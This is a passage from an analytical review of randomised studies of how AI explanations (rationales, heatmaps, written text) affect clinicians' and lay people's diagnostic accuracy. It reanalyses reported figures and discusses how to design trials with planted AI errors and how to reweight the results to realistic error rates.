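Spitzer and colleagues knew about the difference in the model's accuracy and checked in two ways whether it explained their result. They first ran a regression that controlled for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.65 times as high with rationales as with plain output (p = 0.016).

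They then kept only the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with rationales, 89.6% with plain output, 95.8% with the list and 77.6% without AI. Rationales no longer had a significant effect.

The researchers reply that this restriction discards the cases where AI support most affected radiologists' decisions. That is probably true, but it only partly defends the finding. The discarded cases include those where GPT-4 got the diagnosis right in one format and wrong in another. In those cases, radiologists who saw the rationale may have done better because they received a better prediction.

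The restricted analysis is still only weak evidence of no effect. The percentages and group sizes are consistent with a set of just eight cases, and scores of 90% or more leave little room for improvement. Even so, scores were 4.4 points higher with rationales than with plain output. The regression uses all 20 cases, but it has to compare answers to different cases. A diagnosis that GPT-4 reached only by reasoning in steps may be harder or easier for radiologists than one it reached in every format, and controlling for correctness does not remove any such difference.

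How often radiologists followed the model is more informative than either check. When the model was right, radiologists gave its diagnosis in about 92% of answers with rationales and 89% with plain output. When it was wrong, they did so in about 30% and 28%, respectively. These rates are calculated from the reported percentages and group sizes.

Radiologists averaged 14.8 correct answers on the 16 cases the model got right with rationales, and 13.3 on the 15 it got right with plain output. The difference of about 1.45 answers out of 20, or 7.2 points, accounts for the entire advantage. Roughly 0.9 of those answers come from the additional case the model got right, and the other 0.5 or so come from radiologists following correct predictions more often.

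So there is little sign that rationales helped radiologists catch errors more than plain output did. The researchers base their case for that benefit mainly on the list format, where radiologists adopted a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. This is a good reason to be wary of lists, but it doesn't show that a rationale protects anyone who would otherwise have seen a short answer.

### Medical students choosing a drug

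In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which medical students saw an AI's reasoning as well as its recommendations, and kept the AI's accuracy the same in both groups. The 257 students were in their clinical years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, with a recommendation from GPT-4o on each. For a 68-year-old man with an earlier heart attack and abnormal blood fats, for example, students shown the reasoning read a comparison of his results with the recommended limits and an argument for a statin.

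For each question, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then divided the points again after seeing the AI's advice. They were paid under a scoring rule that earned them the most, on average, if they reported what they really believed. "Accuracy" here means the number of points placed on the correct drug.

| What students saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
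|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Explanation effect | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The AI was right on 73.3% of the questions in both groups, so the decomposition formula gives a total effect of (0.733 × 6.3) − (0.267 × 4.9) = 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time.

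Some of the 6.3-point gain may come from students who already favoured the right drug and became more confident in it, so the gain does not mean that six more students in a hundred chose that drug.

The effects were largest where the student's first choice differed from the AI's advice:

| Student's first choice | AI | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
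| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The two middle rows resemble RAIR and RSR, but they are average probabilities, not shares of cases. They add up to 110.3 without explanations and 109.7 with them. By this rough test, the explanations moved students towards the AI but left their ability to tell good advice from bad about the same. Khanna and colleagues, however, conclude that explanations made this ability worse, and attribute the harm to language models writing equally fluent arguments for right and wrong answers. They measured how far each student's spread of points moved after the advice, on a scale from 0 to about 1.41. Explanations increased the average movement by 0.084 where the AI was wrong and by only 0.030 where it was right. This comparison may overstate the harm, because fewer students would already have favoured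 the AI's drug where it was wrong, so they probably had more room to move.

Explanations also made the students more certain. On a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly) to 1 (all points on one drug), certainty rose by 0.032 where the AI was right and by 0.046 where it was wrong.

The estimate of harm may rest on only four questions. The reported totals work out at exactly 11 correct and 4 incorrect recommendations per student, which suggests that all the students answered the same 15 questions. If so, one especially convincing explanation of a wrong recommendation could account for much of the 4.9-point loss. The statistical analysis allows for differences between students, but a different set of questions could still give a different estimate.

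Half of the students in each group saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues expected the probabilities to make students more careful with explanations, but explanations lowered accuracy on wrong advice by 6.6 points with probabilities and by 3.1 points without them. The researchers interpret this as evidence that explanations lead students to treat an honest display of uncertainty as certainty. The 3.5-point difference between these losses has a standard error of roughly 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

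The results for students who saw no explanation show more clearly why the groups being compared have to see the AI's confidence displayed in the same way. When the AI was wrong, these students' accuracy was 18.2% if they saw probabilities and 10.4% if they saw a single recommendation. If the researchers had shown probabilities to only one of the groups they were comparing, they could have mistaken this difference for an effect of the explanation.

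### Inferring trust from a change of belief

The students reported their beliefs before and after the advice, so Khanna and colleagues could estimate how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. They used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

An AI with 73% accuracy recommends the correct drug 73% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, it recommends any particular wrong one 6.75% of the time. It is therefore about 10.8 times as likely to recommend a given drug when that drug is correct as when it isn't, so a student who believes the 73% figure should multiply her odds on the recommended drug by 10.8. If she began with 30 points on it, she should end with about 82.

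The researchers run this calculation backwards. Let *a* be the share of points a student gives the AI's drug before the advice, and *b* the share afterwards:

implied accuracy ÷ (1 − implied accuracy) = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *a*) ÷ 4*a*]

A student who moves from 30% to 85% has an implied accuracy of 0.77, slightly above the AI's real accuracy. (The paper uses the same example but gives the result as about 0.85, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

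| | Implied accuracy where the AI was right | Implied accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.839 | 0.758 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.882 | 0.792 |

The paper's summary emphasises that students who saw explanations treated the AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. But students who saw no explanations treated it as 10.9 points more accurate than it was. The effect of explanations on this measure is 4.3 points where the AI was right and about 3 where it was wrong.

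The measure also assumes that students revise their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires, which people rarely do. It assumes too that the AI's errors fall evenly on the wrong drugs, but in an exam question one wrong option is usually much more tempting than the rest. Any student who ends with all 100 points on the AI's drug gets an implied accuracy of 1, unless she also started with all 100 there. In that case the formula is undefined, so the measure, like the weight of advice, fails for people who were already certain of the AI's answer before they saw it.

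These problems affect both groups, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's level. But the difference does depend on an assumption in the researchers' model, that an explanation carries no information about which drug is correct. Suppose a student reads that the patient's triglycerides are far above the recommended limit, remembers what she learned about treating this, and moves to 95% for a good reason. The formula counts this as trusting the AI too much. A higher implied accuracy could therefore be due to overtrust or learning when the AI's advice was correct. Learning is a less likely reason when the AI was wrong, and the estimated increase was smaller in those cases.

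### Skin images for lay people and for physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared four formats: the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or with a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The study also varied whether participants diagnosed before or after seeing the AI's output.

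A separate classifier made the predictions and GPT-4V only explained them, so adding an explanation could not change the predicted diagnosis. This avoids the main problem in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues.

The 623 lay participants decided whether each of 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on 10 of the 12 for every participant. The changes below are measured from participants' unaided first answers, so they describe only those who diagnosed before seeing the AI.

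| What lay people saw | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures come from the preprint. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the published article gives the same figures for written explanations and the same 14.6-point loss with the prediction alone.

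Written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong (bottom row minus top row). With an AI that is right on 10 cases in 12, the net effect is a gain of 2.9 points. The formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but the additional loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong was significant (p = 0.035). Heatmaps and similar images produced smaller changes in the same directions.

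The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time.

Both the preprint and the published article report that the prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the study, writes that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. Their average was highest in that condition, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4.4-point advantage. The experiment is too small to show whether the text lowered physicians' performance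 or had no effect.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, because a physician checks the explanation against what she knows, whereas a lay person uses it to form an opinion. That is plausible, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. If the eight combinations of format and order were about equal in size, each had 19 physicians, who saw two or three wrong predictions apiece. At 11.5% accuracy, each group would have had only five or six correct answers for the AI to overturn. Accuracy also would not change if a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis.

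To separate expertise from difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. This definition doesn't distinguish copying the AI from lacking knowledge. If physicians who are right 11.5% of the time ignored the AI completely, about three-quarters of them would still miss every case the AI got wrong. Students may appear more deferential partly because they know less dermatology. The same ambiguity affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI.

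Written explanations may also have helped the physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. The confidence results in the staged studies did not rule out this benefit. But the comparison is with unaided diagnosis, so the AI's prediction could have produced some of the improvement.

### Diagnosing before or after the AI

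Half of the design varied when participants saw the AI's output. Human-first participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the output. AI-first participants had the output from the start. The researchers then hid it and asked them to reconsider, so everyone made two decisions per image.

Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, and neither difference was significant. But the share of deferential participants was generally higher when the AI came first. Among lay people the increase averaged 8.4 points, though it was not significant for any single format. Among physicians the largest increase, 19 points, came with written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article from the lead author's department, also reports that deference was particularly strong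 among physicians who saw written explanations first.

With a fairly accurate AI, one would expect more deference to leave accuracy unchanged, since extra copying adds correct answers as well as wrong ones. The definition of deference causes less trouble here than in the comparison of students with physicians, because random assignment should have put equally knowledgeable people in both orders. However, each combination had only about 19 physicians, so an increase of 19 points is three or four people.

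Huang and colleagues found the opposite, with endocrinologists ending up closer to the AI when they had diagnosed first. The dermatology experiment is better evidence because it used random assignment and larger groups. It supports the concern that human-first studies understate how much clinicians copy the AI in practice, but it can't show by how much, because the AI's output was visible during the final decision in one order and hidden in the other.

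Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI. The increase in deference supports this, and the equal final accuracy suggests that it has little downside. But committing first is not enough, since the 21.1-point loss in their lay results occurred among people who had already given their own answer.

### Why the conclusions differ

Spitzer and colleagues favour step-by-step rationales. Khanna and colleagues would show explanations selectively, for instance to less competent physicians. Xu and colleagues would fit the explanation to the user's expertise.

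| | AI accuracy without and with the explanation | Explanation effect overall | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | 75%, 80% | +7.2 points | followed it slightly more | followed it about equally |
| Medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | 73%, 73% | +3.3 points | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Lay people (Xu and colleagues) | 83%, 83% | +2.9 points | +4.8 points | −6.5 points |
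| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | about 79% in both | −8.1 points (not significant) | not given by format | no clear change |

The results for the students and the lay people were closely similar, although the two groups came from different countries and did different tasks. In both groups, written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The AI was equally accurate with and without explanations, and people got enough cases right on their own that wrong explanations could lower their scores. The overall gains occurred mostly because the AI was right in about three-quarters of the cases or more.

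Setting aside the model's additional correct answer reduces the radiologists' benefit from 7.2 points to about 2.5, which is close to the other two totals.

The radiologists and students still handled wrong advice differently. The radiologists rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses with or without a rationale, while the students ended with only 9% to 14% of their points on the correct drug when the AI was wrong. Years of practice may have protected the radiologists. The short, plausible rationales in the plain output may also have hidden some harm, because any persuasive effect they had would have been present in both groups.

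How the explanations were produced may also matter. GPT-4 wrote the rationales shown to radiologists while working towards a diagnosis, so readers might have been able to spot a mistaken step. GPT-4V was given the classifier's diagnosis and wrote a justification for it, whether or not the diagnosis was correct, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone. No experiment here gave the same readers both kinds of text, so this is a guess.

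It is too early to rely on expertise as a general protection against wrong AI suggestions. Even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues misjudged more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. The physicians in the dermatology study gave too few correct answers to test whether expertise protects.

A direct test on practising clinicians would need to be much larger. For an 80% chance of detecting a 6.5-point loss like the lay people's, researchers would need roughly 930 answers to wrong predictions in each group, assuming clinicians are right about half the time when the AI is wrong. If each radiologist sees five wrong predictions, each group needs 190 or more radiologists, compared with the 24 and 23 in Spitzer and colleagues' groups. Researchers can reduce the number of radiologists needed by planting additional errors (see "Testing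 with wrong predictions and wrong explanations").

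## Testing with wrong predictions and wrong explanations

Researchers often arrange for the AI to be wrong more often than it would be in a hospital, so that a trial needs fewer radiologists. To collect 930 answers to wrong predictions in each group, a trial needs 186 radiologists per group if each sees five AI errors, but only 47 if each sees twenty.

Wrong predictions are worth including in a test because copying the software and checking its output then lead to different answers. If the software labels a benign breast lump as cancer because a metal clip lies next to it, a radiologist who copies the label is wrong, but one who inspects the lump may well be right. A heatmap centred on the clip gives her another reason to doubt the label.

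But clinicians can make the same mistakes as the AI without its help, as the lung pathology trial showed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions during every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only 140. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations where it was visible and 40.4% where it was hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the effect of seeing the suggestions is uncertain. In a test of explanations, the corresponding baseline is how often clinicians match the AI's wrong prediction when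 they see it without an explanation.

### Where the errors come from

The simplest source of wrong predictions is the AI's own mistakes at their natural rate. These mistakes are realistic but rare unless the cases are hard. The assistant in the Spanish study was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations because the researchers had picked difficult cases. Natural errors also tend to fall on cases that clinicians find hard, so clinicians' low accuracy on those cases may have little to do with the AI's advice.

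Researchers can instead oversample errors, choosing cases so that the AI's real mistakes make up a larger share. Djoumessi and colleagues did this when they fixed their model's accuracy at 75%. The mistakes and explanations are still genuine, but the problem of difficulty remains.

Oversampling doesn't guarantee enough data either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each judged four children's records, two of them with software that underlined autism-related behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers included cases where the suggestion was wrong. Trainees were right 68.75% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. The reported percentages imply that trainees made only four decisions with a wrong suggestion, and people choosing by coin toss would get all four wrong about 6% of the time.

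Researchers can plant errors by changing the AI's output, as Dratsch and colleagues did. They can then show the same case to some clinicians with the right prediction and to others with a wrong one, so differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. But they also have to supply an explanation for a mistake that no model made. A neat box drawn around a harmless shadow may be more or less persuasive than a real model's heatmap would have been.

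A systematically biased model avoids that problem. Researchers train a model to rely on something irrelevant, such as the patient's age, and present it as a diagnostic tool. It makes mistakes in a predictable pattern, and the same model produces the heatmaps that accompany them.

### Right and wrong explanations

Either a prediction or its explanation can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose software attributes a hazy patch on a chest X-ray to bleeding, and its written explanation accurately describes the patch's position and size. If the patch is really fluid from heart failure, the prediction is wrong although most of the explanation is true.

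Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) named the four combinations in *Fool Me Once?*. The last three columns of the table show, in simplified form, how three hypothetical clinicians would do on a yes-or-no diagnosis. The first copies every prediction. The second accepts a prediction only if its explanation seems correct, and is good at judging explanations. The third ignores the explanation and checks the image expertly.

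| Prediction | Explanation | Name | Copies the prediction | Judges by the explanation | Checks the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Convincing | right | right | right |
| Right | Wrong | Confusing | right | wrong | right |
| Wrong | Wrong | Revealing | wrong | right | right |
| Wrong | Right | Misleading | wrong | wrong | right |

Convincing cases can't distinguish the three clinicians. Revealing cases identify the copier, and explanations should be most useful in these cases. Misleading cases test whether a clinician still considers the patient when the explanation is good.

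In confusing cases, the prediction is right but the explanation is poor. Clinicians who copy the prediction get these cases right, while those who read the explanation get them wrong. Lower accuracy than in the prediction-only condition is evidence that clinicians were reading the explanations, even though it is bad for their patients. If a poor explanation has no effect, whether the prediction is right or wrong, clinicians may not be using it at all.

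Clinicians often can't tell whether an explanation is correct, though the scheme assumes they can. A false rationale can sound plausible, like the fluent arguments for wrong drugs in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues. A clinician who judges by such an explanation will be wrong on a case that the table classes as revealing.

### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues tested the scheme on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with the AI's prediction alone, 20 with a heatmap added, 20 with a written explanation added, and 20 with both. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers oversampled the model's errors so that 30% of its suggestions were wrong.

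Three experienced radiologists decided which suggestions were right and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much of each explanation was factually correct. The researchers then split the explanations at the median rating. The ratings measure whether an explanation is correct about the patient's image, not whether it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both (p < 0.05 for each). In cases where the suggestion was wrong but the explanation was highly rated, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI when shown text than when shown no explanation.

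The same readiness to agree helped when the AI's suggestion was correct but its explanation was poor. Accuracy in these cases was 6.6 points higher with text than with heatmaps, and 5.7 points higher than with both together. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, agreeing 3.5 points more often, regardless of whether it is right, would add only 1.4 points to accuracy, so it isn't surprising that the overall scores were similar.

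The combination of text and heatmap did best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the prediction (convincing and revealing cases together), raising accuracy by 6.3 points over the prediction alone (p < 0.005). When the two did not match, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points (p < 0.05) and the combination lowered it by 3.9 (p = 0.06). Participants seem to have used the quality of the heatmap as a clue to whether the prediction was right. Text alone had no comparable effect in either direction.

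This is useful to developers because it suggests that an explanation needs to get visibly worse when the prediction is wrong. A clinician can't choose to see only the matching cases, because she would already need to know whether the prediction was right.

Participants tended to prefer the versions with which they performed worse. They ranked the text version highest on average and heatmaps lowest, below the version with no explanation. They also judged the heatmap version to be 17% less accurate than the text version, although the same classifier made all the predictions. Some of the apparent protection from heatmaps may therefore come from distrust. Distrust can't explain all of it, because the effect of a heatmap depended on whether its quality matched the correctness of the prediction.

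Despite the 6,800 judgements, the evidence for individual cells is limited. Only 24 of the 80 images had a wrong suggestion, and explanations of wrong suggestions tended to get low ratings, so the misleading cell probably contains a dozen images or fewer. The researchers also rated the explanations the model produced instead of assigning good and bad ones at random, and images that yield accurate explanations may be easier to read. Their statistical model allows for differences in image difficulty, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

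### Heatmaps from a biased model

An AI's mistakes should be easiest to notice when its explanation is a heatmap centred on the wrong part of the body. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and assessed whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause in each case.

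According to The Hospitalist, each participant saw nine patients: two without AI as a baseline, then six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some of the AI predictions came from standard models and others from systematically biased ones. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

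One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the researchers trained a model to estimate age and presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmap highlighted the collarbones and spine instead of the lungs, because it marked signs of age such as low bone density.

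Without AI, participants were right in 73% of their assessments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in the other conditions:

| AI model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% | +1.5 points |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% | +2.2 points |

The biased predictions lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only about a fifth, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, so participants were diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. These are commission errors, like those Skitka's students made when they followed wrong directives.

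Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faulty heatmaps to be obvious and expected participants to notice them. Participants may have barely looked at the heatmaps, or they may have looked without understanding that a bright collarbone meant the model was not using the lungs. About two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased, so they had no reason to look for such a fault. Their answers don't show whether they overlooked the heatmaps or misunderstood them. Training would help with a lack of understanding but perhaps not with inattention.

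Healthcare Dive reports that the researchers also suggested text might describe a model's behaviour better than images. Kayser and colleagues later found that text alone led people to follow wrong suggestions more often, which makes this idea less promising. However, their text described findings in the patient. Neither experiment tested text that describes a fault in the model, such as "this prediction depends mainly on bone density".

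The comparison between the two randomised groups is sound, although a nonsignificant difference can't rule out a modest benefit from heatmaps. The changes from baseline are less reliable because the two patients without AI always came first. The accuracy in the bottom row also mixes harmful and harmless predictions, because a biased model can still be right about some patients. For example, a model that predicts pneumonia in all patients over 80 is right about those who have it.

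### Boxes and example images

Another randomised experiment with chest X-rays, in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation among 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the AI's diagnosis, and others saw a global explanation, a typical example of that diagnosis next to the X-ray. Each physician read eight X-rays, about six with correct advice and two with deliberately wrong advice. The X-rays with wrong advice varied at random between physicians.

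When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images, a significant difference. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, and the difference was not significant. There were only about 430 answers to wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss of several percentage points in accuracy.

Physicians also decided faster with boxes. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they call simple trust, meaning roughly that a physician relies on the advice without verifying it. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, whether the advice was right or wrong. But a physician who agrees quickly may still have verified the advice, because a box can take her straight to the right spot and leave time for a good look. Quick agreement is more worrying when the advice is wrong, although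 even then she may have looked at the box and misread what was inside it.

Boxes helped radiologists only when the AI displayed low confidence, and helped the other physicians only when it displayed high confidence. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical examples for high-confidence advice, so the effect of the displayed confidence can't be separated from the effect of a better explanation.

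Every participant saw the AI's prediction with either boxes or examples as an explanation, and none saw the prediction alone. The results show that boxes and examples had different effects, but not whether either is better than no explanation.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*NEJM AI* published a trial in 2026 that is often cited as evidence of automation bias with language models. Its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using and criticising AI output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

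Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

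If these averages cover all six cases, and the advice did no harm on the three cases where it had no errors, the adjusted loss would be an average of about 28 points on the other three. The loss was probably larger for physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial tested erroneous advice but not explanations, because both groups had access to ChatGPT's recommendations in the same format and no group saw a bare diagnosis. So we can't tell whether the accompanying text made physicians more likely to follow the errors. Sánchez points out that the trial also lacked an untrained comparison group. Every participant had taken the course, and the training did not prevent the harm, but we can't tell whether it reduced it.

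*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, comes closer to testing added information. Seventy-two trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

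The ratings gave no reasons for a diagnosis, so they were not explanations, but the design would work for explanations too. The result may not carry over to errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. Three capable models can probably recognise a mistake that a researcher inserted, but a case confusing enough to mislead ChatGPT may also mislead the other models, and the light could then turn green beside a wrong diagnosis.

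### Obvious errors, subtle errors and suspicion

The harm from a planted error depends on which error the researchers choose. In the experiment with 220 physicians, some saw each X-ray with correct advice and others saw it with wrong advice, so their accuracy can be compared on each X-ray. With both kinds of explanation combined, the gap in accuracy ranged from about 40 points on one X-ray to about 75 on another. A different set of eight X-rays could have produced a noticeably different average gap.

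Clinicians look vigilant if an error is so obvious that anyone would catch it, and biased if it is too subtle for anyone to detect from the case, even though they had no contrary evidence to neglect. In the Pakistani trial, the researchers aimed for subtle, clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify, according to its registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Researchers can check in advance whether errors are detectable by asking similar clinicians to judge the cases unaided. If hardly any of them reach the right diagnosis, researchers can't learn much about over-reliance from that case.

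Researchers also need to choose carefully which outcome to measure. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents saw misleading AI risk estimates with breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they placed in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A researcher who recorded only the category would have counted those decisions as resisting the wrong advice.

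A high error rate can also make clinicians suspicious, which is partly why Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice and why Han and colleagues limited it to a quarter of trials. If clinicians become suspicious, results from later cases understate how readily they would follow a rare error in practice. This is a particular concern when half the cases contain flawed advice, as in the two ChatGPT trials. The risk of suspicion is also a reason to compare how often clinicians accept correct predictions before and after the first error they see.

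Researchers can limit suspicion by showing each clinician a single wrong prediction, near the end. She then sees it in much the same state of mind as she would in a clinic, but the study gets only one informative answer from her. Collecting 930 such answers per group would require 930 clinicians per group. Most researchers will have to show each clinician several errors and accept some suspicion.

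Planted errors usually require deception too. Jabbour's participants believed that an age detector was a pneumonia detector. Kayser and colleagues told theirs that each condition used a different AI model, so that experience with one kind of explanation would not affect their opinion of the next. A clinician who knows that researchers have inserted mistakes will look for them, so full disclosure beforehand would spoil the measurement. But researchers can truthfully say at the start that the software makes mistakes, without saying where. Afterwards they should go through the wrong cases with participants, because a student who accepted a planted diagnosis could otherwise leave with a false idea of what pneumonia looks like.

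### How many wrong cases to include

The number of wrong cases determines how precisely a study can measure over-reliance. If clinicians are right on a share *r* of *n* independent answers, the standard error of that share is:

standard error = √(*r* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

With *r* at 50%, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points for 80 answers and 11.2 for 20. If an AI is right on 80 cases and wrong on 20, the standard error is therefore twice as large for the cases it gets wrong, assuming clinicians are equally accurate on both sets.

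Suppose a trial of this kind estimates the explanation effect with a standard error of 2 points where the AI is right and 4 points where it is wrong. With 50 right and 50 wrong predictions instead, both standard errors would be about 2.5 points. The researchers would lose a little precision on correct predictions but measure over-reliance on wrong ones much more precisely. Using an equal split doesn't imply that half of a hospital's AI predictions are wrong, as long as the researchers don't report the unweighted overall effect as the one to expect in practice.

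### Reweighting to a realistic error rate

Researchers can estimate the explanation effect in practice by using the earlier decomposition formula with the hospital's value of *p* instead of the experiment's.

Suppose half of the predictions in an experiment are wrong, and an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points where the AI is right and lowers it by 10 where it is wrong. The raw total is (0.5 × 5) − (0.5 × 10) = −2.5 points, so the explanation looks harmful. If the AI is right on 95% of cases in practice, the total becomes (0.95 × 5) − (0.05 × 10) = 4.25 points, and the same explanation looks helpful. The sign changes at the accuracy where gain and loss balance:

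break-even accuracy = loss where the AI is wrong ÷ (gain where it is right + loss where it is wrong)

In this example, it is 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%.

In the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes raised accuracy by 7.5 points compared with example images when the advice was correct, and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong. The net advantage of boxes is 5.0 points at the study's rate of about 75% correct advice, and would be 7.0 points at 95%. The choice between the two explanations therefore doesn't depend much on the error rate here, though the 2.5-point loss is too uncertain to show how boxes affect over-reliance.

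If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, the Pakistani trial's loss of 28 points per flawed case would average 1.4 points across all cases, compared with flawless advice. The trial doesn't show whether physicians would do better without ChatGPT, because no group worked without it.

Jabbour's results should be weighted instead by the share of predictions that come from a biased model. Without heatmaps, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3, so AI assistance would have no net effect on accuracy if about 20% of predictions were biased. With heatmaps, the changes were +4.4 and −9.1 points, which raises that share to about 33%. If these averages were exact, a hospital using heatmaps could have a somewhat larger share of biased predictions before AI assistance lowered accuracy overall, but the difference between the two shares depends partly on a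 heatmap effect that was not statistically significant.

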